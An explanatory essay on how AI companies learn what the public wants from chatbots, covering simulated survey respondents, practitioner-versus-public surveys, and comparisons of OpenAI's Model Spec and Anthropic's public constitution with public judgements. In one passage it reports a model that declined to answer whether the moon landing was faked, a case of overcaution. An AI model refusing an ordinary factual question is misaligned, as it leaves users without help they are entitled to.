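Changing the prompt had more worrying effects. In the supermarket story, adding an argument against the student's choice reversed the gap in all four models, from 26 points to −30 for Claude. Adding irrelevant text raised Llama 2's gap from 1 point to 37. Telling the models to reason and then reconsider reduced Claude's gap to 2 points but raised GPT-4's from 8 to 25. The student's nationality also affected some results, but gender rarely did. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but the results give designers a reason to leave their own opinions out of the prompt when asking a model what the public wants.

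### The circularity problem

Companies post-train their models on people's ratings and on rules the companies write themselves. A company that asks its model what the public wants may therefore get an answer that reflects its own earlier assumptions. Suppose a company wrongly believes that most people want a chatbot to be very cautious about medical questions, and trains its model to be cautious. If it then uses the model to simulate users, the simulated users may favour caution too, and the company may take this as evidence that it was right.

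Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this kind of influence in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, which compared the answers of 18 models with those of real survey respondents. All 18 leaned towards socially approved answers and 17 leaned towards avoiding harm, though the differences were small. In a model family with both base and assistant versions available, the assistants generally leaned further in this direction. Even when given descriptions of selfish people who tolerated harm, the three models tested could not give answers less kind or less averse to harm than those of the general public. A designer who used such models to test a rule might therefore miss the objections of the people most likely to oppose it.

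Post-training also makes models worse at predicting what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found this in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using data from 208,021 participants. The gap between base models and assistants was wider in newer models.

Human ratings can introduce their own bias. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) studied seven open reward models, which score a language model's responses during training in place of human raters. The reward models tended to match the opinions of the same groups best, including Americans from the South and people with less formal education, and prompting did not correct this. Outsiders can't easily check for such influences in commercial models. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) concluded that OpenAI's public documents disclose too little about this training for a meaningful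 evaluation of whose views it reflects.

The problem seems smaller when designers ask models for percentages. Li and colleagues found less bias when models predicted a person's choice than when they answered as that person, and Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-training generally improved estimates of percentages. But both studies used ordinary survey questions, and training data contain plenty of evidence about public opinion on those. There are far fewer polls on how chatbots should behave, and companies also train their models more directly on this subject than on any other.

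Li and colleagues could remove most of the bias by measuring how a model answers without a description of the person and subtracting part of that tendency from its other answers. Subtracting about half worked well, but subtracting all of it sometimes overcorrected. They could tell how much to subtract only by comparing the results with real people's answers. Another option is to train models directly on such answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this with 2.9 million responses in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Their best model's predictions for new studies were 26% closer to people's answers than those of the model they started with.

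### Adding a model to a survey

van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider it unreliable to replace people with simulated respondents, and study ways to combine models' predictions with human data instead. Bang and colleagues offer a simple method, which treats a model worth *r* respondents as *r* extra people in a survey of *n*:

combined estimate = (*n* × survey result + *r* × model's estimate) / (*n* + *r*)

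If 52% of 100 respondents support a rule, and a model whose estimates are as accurate as a survey of 23 people estimates 70%, the combined estimate is (100 × 52 + 23 × 70) / 123, or about 55%. On average, such combined estimates are as accurate as a survey of 123 people.

Real survey answers can also improve the model's own estimates. When Bang and colleagues included the results of half a survey in the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates for the other half were worth about 50 respondents, up from 31. When the prompt included the result for the whole population, its estimates for groups, such as young people or Republicans, were worth 163 respondents, up from 27.

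A company with enough money for 50 interviews per question could put every question to 50 people and add the model's estimates, or put half the questions to 100 people each and leave the rest to the model. In Bang and colleagues' test, the first approach was worth 81 respondents per question overall and the second was worth 72. Asking people every question also gives the company a chance to notice when the model is badly wrong. If a model worth 23 respondents is 20 points off, adding its estimate to a survey of 1,000 people would move the result by less than half a point. If the company relied on the model alone, it would be wrong by the full 20 points and have no survey result to reveal the error.

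## Surveys comparing people who build AI with the public

If AI company staff wanted the same things from AI as everyone else, they could follow their own preferences and rarely go wrong, as Miller and Stokes thought politicians could when they shared their voters' views. Several research teams have asked AI practitioners and the public the same questions. Nearly all of these surveys recorded only each group's own views, so they can show how the groups' values and expectations differ, but not how well either group predicts the other's views.

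### Benefits and harms

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the views of 5,410 US adults with those of 1,013 US-based AI experts. The adults came from a panel recruited by random sampling and answered in August 2024. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and answered between August and October 2024.

| | AI experts | US adults |
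|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |

The experts were far more optimistic than the public about most subjects. Elections were an exception, with only about one in ten people in each group expecting AI to be good for them. Both groups also worried more about too little regulation than too much.

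O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, found a similar mixture. They surveyed 4,260 AI researchers worldwide in June and July 2024, using some questions from 2023 surveys of the UK public. They had expected the two groups' opinions to differ markedly, and on benefits they did. Among the researchers, 87% thought AI's benefits at least balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Among the public, 36% didn't think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers.

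The two groups largely agreed on harms. Both most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social interaction.

People can be optimistic about AI's benefits and still worry about its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Luye Bao and others, who grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by their views of AI. About 41% of the scientists thought both the risks and the benefits were high, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive.

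### Different expectations

Many questions about AI's benefits measure what people predict rather than what they value. Someone who expects AI to destroy jobs and someone who expects it to create them may both want more jobs.

Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared what Anthropic's staff and US adults expect from AI. They surveyed 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). They found that 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Both groups could be right about their own work, because a programmer's job may be much easier to automate than a nurse's.

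People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong among staff and the public. The two groups therefore seem to have similar ideas about how automation affects jobs but different ideas about how fast AI will improve. The study's key findings don't include staff estimates of how the public would answer.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. Each participant gave 15 of the 71 scenarios separate ratings for how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and how positive or negative they seemed overall. The experts generally found the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public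 did.

The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit in their overall ratings than the public did. This looks more like a value gap, because two people who see the same risks and benefits in a scenario could still disagree about whether it is good. The groups were close on AI making medical diagnoses and further apart on AI deciding legal cases. These comparisons of single scenarios are rough, since each scenario received only about 25 expert ratings (119 × 15 / 71).

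Practitioners may be more optimistic partly because they use AI more. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025 for its first Public Record, which did not include a staff comparison. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of people who didn't use AI at all. This may be because using AI reassures people, or because people who already like AI use it more. However, of those who used AI daily both at work and at home, 74% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating it, compared with 71% of all respondents.

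### Different values and policies

Whether to train AI on other people's work is more clearly a question of values. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) surveyed 76 practitioners in universities and industry and 212 other people in 2025. They asked whether companies should be allowed to train models on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders. Of the practitioners, 31% were in favor, compared with 4% of the public.

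O'Donovan and colleagues found almost no gap on a similar question. They found that 47% of researchers in universities, 43% in industry and 37% of the UK public chose explicit permission from the original creator. But 25% of the public said they didn't know, compared with 5% of the researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, about 49% of the public (37/75) and between 45% and 49% of the researchers chose explicit permission.

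The practitioners gave similar answers in both studies. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 64% of practitioners opposed training without consent, and more than 65% of O'Donovan and colleagues' researchers wanted either explicit permission or an opt-out for creators. The discrepancy comes from the public samples. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 90% of the public opposed training without consent. In the UK survey, at most 75% can have supported any restriction, because the rest said they didn't know.

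Loakman and Lin found their respondents through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey answers. People with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to take part. In their public sample, 83% judged AI's present effect on society to be negative, whereas only 28% of respondents in the 2023 UK survey thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Opinion may also have become more negative between 2023 and 2025, and the questions were different. The 27-point gap is therefore weak evidence about the size of the disagreement in the wider population.

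Loakman and Lin suggest that the public should become better informed about AI and that practitioners should engage more with people outside the industry. But better information might not change many minds about copyright. About 30% of their public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and presumably knew more about AI than most people, but their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's. Practitioners also stand to gain from free training data, as Loakman and Lin point out, while many other people see AI as a threat to their jobs.

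In an earlier survey covering a wider range of values, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) questioned 743 people chosen to match the US census, 755 crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. Crowdworkers do small online tasks for pay, including labelling data for AI. After the researchers removed people who failed attention checks, 516, 607 and 140 respondents remained.

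Jakesch and colleagues asked a census-matched sample, crowdworkers and AI practitioners to choose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. In the census-matched sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers mostly agreed with this sample. Practitioners were less likely than the census-matched sample to choose safety and performance, and more likely to choose fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity. When asked about particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing patients or recommending films, practitioners also rated most values as less important than the census-matched sample did.

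When other questions set two values against each other, all three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency. They disagreed most about whether to make a system fairer if that made it less accurate. The census-matched sample was almost evenly split, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness. A team that followed its own priorities when designing a loan-approval system might therefore give up accuracy that about half the public would rather keep.

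About 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the census-matched sample. This gap explained about 27% of the difference in how the groups evaluated fairness. Jakesch and colleagues warn that people in homogeneous communities are prone to the false consensus effect, but they did not ask the practitioners to predict the public's choices.

AI researchers and the public can also make similar forecasts but want different policies. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about whether AI could have experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that an AI system with such experiences would exist by 2034 and a 70% chance by 2100. The public's medians were 30% and 60%.

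The public was nevertheless more cautious about what to do. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience and 31% disagreed, compared with 17% and 59% of the researchers. More of the public also wanted governments to regulate such systems now (66%, compared with 41% of the researchers). Different forecasts can hardly explain these gaps. They may reflect different values, or different beliefs about danger, since 59% of the public and 46% of the researchers thought such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI.

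### Who answered the surveys

Few of the researchers invited to these surveys took part. Dreksler and colleagues heard from 6.2% of those who received their email. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 7.6% of the 99,516 people invited started the questionnaire, and 4.3% ended up in the analysis. Researchers who reply may care more about AI's effects on society than those who don't. Dreksler and colleagues reduced this risk by not revealing the exact topic in advance and offering a $50 voucher.

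Selective replies are unlikely to explain the largest gaps. In Pew Research Center's surveys, 56% of the AI experts who replied expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 17% of the public. If the true share among all AI experts were also 17%, optimists would have to have been more than six times as likely to reply as other experts to produce that result. But much smaller biases could create or hide a gap of ten points. If half of all experts held a view and were 1.5 times as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up 60% of the replies.

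The share of men among the experts also affects the comparison. In Pew Research Center's survey, 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected a positive effect. The overall figure was 56%, so about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still 33 points higher than the public's.

The two groups may also be surveyed at different times and in different places. Pew Research Center surveyed both groups within a few months, but O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers from many countries in 2024 with the British public in 2023. They found no substantial differences on major issues between researchers in the UK and the others, but could not check whether British public opinion had changed between the two surveys.

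The mismatch is greatest in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025). It compared the hopes and fears in survey answers from 330 US adults with those in published interviews with 100 prominent AI figures, chosen by *Time* magazine in 2023. The public worried about AI getting out of control, while the prominent figures talked more about regulation. But journalists had tailored each interview to the person's achievements, so someone who didn't mention losing control of AI may not have been asked about it. Moreira and colleagues also suggest that the prominent figures may stress regulation to distract from their interest in making money, but the interviews can't establish that motive.

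Most of the practitioners in these surveys don't write rules for AI models. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Views on training data differed little between universities and industry, but views on AI companies differed more. Pew Research Center found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. Only 15% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. A sample of mostly academic researchers may therefore make AI companies' staff look closer to the public than they are.

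### What AI researchers guess about the public

O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers whether the public worries too much about AI's risks. Researchers in industry were more likely to agree than those in universities. These answers can't be scored as predictions of how worried the public is, because one researcher may know exactly how worried people are and think they should worry less, while another may agree only because they overestimate that worry.

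Dreksler and colleagues asked participants for their own forecasts, then had them guess the median answers of AI researchers and of the US public. About half the participants estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034. The table shows their guesses.

| Who guessed | Whose median they guessed | Actual median | Median guess | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
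| AI researchers | US public | 30% | 50% | 53% |
| US public | US public | 30% | 40% | 44% |
| AI researchers | AI researchers | 25% | 50% | 44% |
| US public | AI researchers | 25% | 50% | 48% |

The typical researcher overestimated the public's median by 20 points, while the typical member of the public overestimated it by only 10. A guess of 50% would have been as accurate as the typical researcher's. The researchers were no better at predicting one another's answers, so their error can't be due only to a lack of contact with the public. On average, however, they correctly guessed that the public would give a higher probability than researchers, while the public wrongly expected researchers to give the higher one.

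The other participants named the year by which such a system would be 50% likely to exist. The median answer was 2050 in both groups. The typical participant guessed their own group's answer correctly but expected the other group to choose an earlier year. Researchers guessed 2040 for the public, and the public guessed 2035 for researchers. Dreksler and colleagues say it is unclear whether these errors come from the wording of the questions or from how people think about others' views on the subject. Many people may also have answered 50% to the probability question because they had no idea.

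This is direct evidence of prediction error among AI researchers, but it concerns a forecast about technology, which few people probably had a settled view on. Researchers might be better at guessing how many people want a chatbot to refuse a request, or think a company should pay artists for training data, because such questions are closer to everyday life. They might also be worse, because they could project their own values.

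There appears to be no published study in which AI practitioners or AI policymakers estimate how many members of the public hold a particular value or policy preference about AI. Researchers have mostly asked policymakers for their own opinions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), for example, covers surveys of officials from 2022 and 2023, and notes that studies of political elites' views on AI are relatively scarce.

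*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) asked experts to predict what share of citizens will believe that digital minds exist ten years after someone creates the first one. The median answer among specialists in AI research and policy was 57.5%. They also guessed one another's answers well, with an average guess of 53.9%. But agreement among experts is no sign that they are right about the public, and nobody can check this forecast unless someone creates a digital mind and ten years pass.

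## Company rules for AI compared with public judgements

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people how AI models should behave and compared the answers with rules their own staff wrote. Neither comparison included predictions by the staff who wrote the rules, so the results show how far the rules differ from public judgements but not how well those staff can predict them.

### Who writes the rules

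OpenAI explained in March 2026 that anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications contribute, and a broad group from several departments approves the final text. Changes usually start with public complaints, problems that staff notice during testing, new safety policies or new products. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company says that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the model within them.

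A small group of developers chose the principles for the version of Anthropic's constitution published in 2023. Askell is the primary author of the 2026 version. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) lists the 2023 version's sources, which included the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, good practice in online safety, and principles proposed by other organisations. Anthropic's broader aim at the time, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), was to train models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

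### How OpenAI compared its Spec with public rankings

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, though they could write their comments in their own language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy.

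Each prompt came with four responses. OpenAI had a model write three of them to reflect different opinions about the ideal answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the responses and explained their choices.

The Spec contains rules and examples but no rankings, so OpenAI's researchers had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses by applying the Spec. They call this system the Model Spec Ranker. On average, people agreed with it about 80% of the time.

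OpenAI's announcement does not define "agreed", and the result that chance would give depends on the definition.

| What counts as agreement on four responses | Agreement expected from a random ranking |
|---|---|
| Putting two responses in the same order | 1/2, or 50% |
| Choosing the same best response | 1/4, or 25% |
| Putting all four in the same order | 1/24, or about 4% |

The first definition seems the most likely. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same OpenAI researchers, measures agreement by splitting each ranking into pairs. Four responses make six pairs, so a random ranking would get three right on average, and 80% agreement means getting 4.8 right. On the scale used earlier for surrogates, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, this is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.6.

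OpenAI's wording suggests that the 80% measures the Ranker's agreement with individual people, not with the crowd's average ranking. If so, two participants chosen at random would have put a pair in the same order at least 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, because no single ranking can match more people than the majority does. If the 80% instead refers to the crowd's average ranking, individuals may have agreed with the Ranker much less.

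To compare topics, OpenAI had GPT-5 Thinking rate how relevant each conversation was to each part of the Spec. Agreement was high on honesty about uncertainty, fairness, objectivity and not overstepping what the user asked for. Disagreement was mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose agreement is 85% on five sixths of the prompts and 55% on the remaining sixth, which covers sex and politics. The average is then 80%. If half the prompts covered sex and politics, the average would be 70%, even with the same Spec and the same opinions.

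### Which changes OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's researchers looked for patterns in the largest disagreements and used two methods to turn them into proposed changes. In the first, a reasoning model proposed new wording and kept it if the Ranker then agreed with participants more often. In the second, a researcher wrote proposals based on participants' comments, and a model checked whether the comments supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

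OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. Some were clarifications, where participants wanted something the Spec was meant to say but did not express clearly. Others would have changed a principle. OpenAI was less willing to change rules that users and developers can't override.

One clarification concerned political persuasion, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new text allows political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, and explicitly mentions politicians, parties and campaigns. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains the new wording, along with an example in which the assistant writes a speech supporting an election candidate.

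Two other passages in that version match what participants wanted. In one, the assistant writes a paragraph against "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people, and a note says the assistant can criticise pseudoscience. In the other, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy rope, and the assistant responds with concern instead of naming a shop. OpenAI may have added these passages for other reasons.

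OpenAI did not adopt two popular proposals. Many participants wanted the model to produce political content tailored to particular people, and many supported erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI, the company rejected the first because of the risk of large-scale political targeting, and postponed the second until it had better safeguards.

The October 2025 Spec illustrates its rule on political targeting with a 41-year-old father of two daughters who plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the assistant to change his mind. The assistant may give him general arguments for the other candidate, but not arguments tailored to him. His request is harmless if he is honest, but the assistant can't check whether he is. OpenAI explains that if the assistant did tailor its arguments, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

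Neither decision shows that OpenAI misjudged public opinion. On erotica, the Spec notes that many users and developers had already supported a "grown-up mode" after its first version came out in May 2024, so the study mostly confirmed what the company knew. On political targeting, OpenAI heard what people wanted and decided against it.

This may not be a true value gap either. Participants considered each prompt separately, while OpenAI was thinking about hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI acknowledges that participants did not have to weigh erotica against children's safety, for example. The study measured their first preferences, and some might have agreed with the company after considering such risks. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the new wording was what they had meant.

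Public disagreement with a company's rule is better evidence of a mistake when the rule is a default than when it protects other people. A default, unlike a protective rule, is a guess about what users want, so it is wrong if most of them want something else.

### What produced the 80% agreement

Participants never read the Spec. They could like the responses it favors and still object to the rules or to OpenAI's power to set them. For example, someone might prefer a balanced answer about basic income but dislike a company having a policy on how its chatbot discusses economics. A person could also approve of every rule but disagree with the Ranker about what the rules require.

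OpenAI also chose the prompts and the responses. A participant who disliked all four responses could still rank them in the same order as the Ranker, so agreement doesn't show that any of them was good enough. Some of the pairs may also have been easy to judge. If one response in a set is confused or badly written, almost everybody will rank it last, and so will a model, whatever the Spec requires.

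A more serious problem with the Ranker is that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on data about human preferences before asking it to apply the Spec. OpenAI says this probably influenced the model's interpretation, and the model might have matched participants fairly well without seeing the Spec. OpenAI could measure how much the Spec contributed by having the same model rank the responses without it and comparing the results, but the announcement doesn't report such a test.

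The follow-up study gives some reason to suspect that the model's general ability to predict what people like contributed a lot. Participants had also rated and written criteria for a good response to each prompt. When Hitzig and colleagues scored the original responses by these criteria, the scores put 61% of pairs in the same order as the crowd did. With a shorter list of criteria for each prompt, the figure was 58%. The Ranker, applying OpenAI's document, seems to have predicted the participants' rankings better than their own criteria did.

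The Spec probably didn't describe the participants' values better than they did themselves. More likely, GPT-5 Thinking used what it had learned about people's tastes, or the method of scoring responses by the criteria was too crude. The two studies may also have calculated agreement differently. In any case, the 80% reflects both the Spec and the model. This is a version of the circularity problem discussed earlier, in which a company uses a model it has trained to check its own assumptions about the public.

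### How much people disagree about the responses

Hitzig and colleagues wanted to know why people preferred one response to another. After ranking the responses to a prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. For a prompt in which a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued, one criterion was to warn the user about the legal risks. After the researchers removed unusable entries, 986 prompts remained, with about 15 criteria each. Responses that met more of the popular criteria scored higher.

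They then tested whether these scores could predict new rankings. For 140 of the prompts, they had a model rewrite the crowd's favourite response in two ways. One rewrite added things the criteria called for, and the other was meant only to be clearer and more helpful. The researchers recruited 982 people to rank the original and the two rewrites, including 685 from the first study and 297 new participants from 31 countries.

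| What the scores predicted | Success rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two responses an individual preferred | A little over 60% | 50% |
| Which of two responses the crowd ranked higher, all criteria | 75% | 50% |
| Which of two responses the crowd ranked higher, up to four main criteria per prompt | 76% | 50% |

The scores worked about as well for the new participants as for the people who had supplied the criteria. They were more reliable when one response scored much higher than the other, and barely better than chance when the scores were close.

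Disagreement between people can explain why the scores predicted the crowd better than they predicted individuals. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of people prefer one response and 30% the other. A score that identifies the more popular response 75% of the time will match an individual's choice

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

of the time, as in the study. Even a perfect score would match individuals only 70% of the time. Two people chosen at random would agree with each other 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, not much more often than if they had flipped coins.

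The true majorities probably averaged no more than 70%. They could have been somewhat smaller and still produced the same 60%, because scores tend to be most accurate where opinion is most lopsided, which would raise their accuracy in predicting individuals' judgements. But the three responses were versions of one popular answer, and people would presumably agree more about responses that differed more.

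Hitzig and colleagues point out that when opinion is split like this, there may be no single behaviour for a model to aim for. If a chatbot pleases 60% of users, changing its default might please only another 10%, and letting users choose for themselves could help more.

### A constitution written by the public

Two years before OpenAI's study, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to write rules for AI. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 Americans chosen to match the adult population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

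Participants used a website called Polis to vote on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after voting on at least 30. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed or rewrote statements that were repetitive, offensive, unclear or impossible to train a model on, such as a demand that the AI report crimes. This left 275 statements.

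To choose among these, the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of agreement in one group by the share in the other:

consensus = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose group A contains three quarters of the participants and group B the rest. If 98% of group A and 60% of group B agree with a statement, it has 88.5% support overall and a consensus score of 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59. A statement that 86% of each group supports is slightly less popular overall, but scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution. This scoring method protects a minority from rules that most of its members dislike.

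*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that the principles participants vote for govern the model even when the person using it rejected some or all of them. Rules written by a company's employees also apply to users who disagree with them, but the company doesn't present those rules as having the authority of a public vote.

Huang and colleagues set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. When they labelled and compared the ideas in each document, about half of the concepts overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, clear language and the needs of people with disabilities. It also mostly described what a model should do, while Anthropic's mostly described what a model should avoid.

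Participants never voted on most of Anthropic's principles, so the 50% overlap does not mean that the public rejected the other half. Many people who would have agreed with a rule on privacy, for example, may not have thought to propose one. Comparing the 50% with OpenAI's 80% can't show which company's rules are closer to public opinion, because the 50% measures overlap between the ideas in two documents, while the 80% measures agreement between judgements about responses.

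The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. In this kind of training, an AI picks whichever of two responses better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and the developers train the model to produce more responses like those picked.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Test of general knowledge and language | 72.3% | 72.4% |
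| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness score from human raters | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness score from human raters | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows are Elo scores. A lead of 22 points means winning about 53% of comparisons, so raters only slightly preferred the model trained on Anthropic's rules when judging harmlessness. The difference in helpfulness was too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability.

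The models did answer some questions differently. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. On political opinion questions, however, the public model declined more often. The researchers attribute both differences to the public model's principles on objectivity.

Two constitutions that share only half their concepts produced models that raters could hardly tell apart on these measures. Comparing written principles may therefore exaggerate how differently two models will behave. But the tests were standard ones that did not check whether each model followed its own constitution, and they may have missed differences that matter to users. The raters were paid workers from another company, not the people who had proposed the principles, so the experiment can't show whether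 those people would have preferred the model trained on their own rules.

According to *Decoding Alignment*, Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for Claude 3, released in 2024. The public version had already stressed disability rights.

### Later efforts to collect public input

OpenAI ran pilot studies before its August 2025 project. *Sharing the latest model spec* reports that about 1,000 people reviewed the model's behaviour and proposed rules. The company said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, but early results had led to some changes in the February 2025 version of the spec.

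Other projects have collected more ratings from more varied people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes PRISM, a 2024 project that began at the University of Oxford and recruited people from 33 countries that earlier datasets had underrepresented. Meta's Community Alignment project recruited 15,000 people in five countries through the polling company YouGov. Developers can use these records of which responses people prefer to train models, but the datasets were not designed to check a company's written rules.

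In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in public input through collective alignment. Its October 2026 update reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America, the update also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. Few people would vote against any of the five values, so it is harder to learn what people want a model to do by asking them to vote on those values.

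### Agreeing on a principle but not on a case

The Americans who voted on principles agreed with one another more than the people who ranked responses in the CoVal study. Huang and colleagues measured how divisive each statement was with the formula

polarisation = 1 − |share agreeing − share disagreeing|,

which gives 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone votes the same way. The median was 0.25. If nobody passes, this means that 87.5% vote one way and 12.5% the other. The CoVal results suggest typical majorities of at most about 70%. The two studies used different people and tasks, but part of the difference may come from asking about general statements in one and particular responses in the other.

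People who want different things can agree with the same general statement. Suppose that 90% of the public agree that a chatbot should be objective. Of these, 60% think it should state which side the evidence supports, and 40% think it should present both sides equally. Whichever rule the company chooses, many people who agreed with objectivity will dislike it. If the company follows the larger group, those who dislike the rule will make up 0.9 × 40% = 36% of the public.

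Similarly, participants in OpenAI's study mostly agreed with the Ranker about responses that tested objectivity, but one of the largest gaps between their judgements and the Ranker's concerned criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People who value objectivity can still disagree about whether an objective chatbot should call a popular theory false. Huang and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour or having them judge particular cases.

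Summaries can also hide disagreement. In the CoVal data on the manager who doesn't want to hire women, participants on average favored a clear moral objection to discrimination, but also a neutral tone that does not scold the user. A carefully worded response could perhaps do both. The researchers' short list for this prompt left out both criteria and kept four that fit together easily, such as warning about the legal risks.

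Principles can also conflict. Huang and colleagues chose each principle separately and left the model to resolve any conflicts. A person might vote for both honesty and kindness without saying which matters more when a friend's novel is bad. OpenAI writes that "be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". In its Spec, OpenAI resolves this conflict by instructing the model to be polite but not to tell white lies. Public support for honesty and kindness does not show that people would choose the same solution.

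People applying the same written rule may reach different answers. OpenAI gives the example of the rule that its model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". One reader might think this covers a request for a one-sided essay denying climate change, while another might think "generally" allows the model to refuse. OpenAI says that such different readings could lead to different rankings, and that the Ranker's results may change with the model used. Part of the 20% disagreement may therefore be about what the Spec means.

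Some of it may also come from people changing their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found that people can give quite different ratings to requests that mean the same thing. If one choice in ten differed from what a person would usually choose, that person would agree with themselves on two occasions only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and a ranker that knew everyone's usual choices would score 90%. To measure this, researchers would have to ask the same people to rank the same responses twice. Hitzig and colleagues brought back 685 participants, but had them rank mostly new responses.

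Examples can make a written rule clearer. The October 2025 Spec shows the assistant refusing to write "no white people" in a roommate advertisement but agreeing to write "no parents". Someone who supports a general rule against discrimination can see from these examples where OpenAI draws the line, and might object to allowing "no parents".

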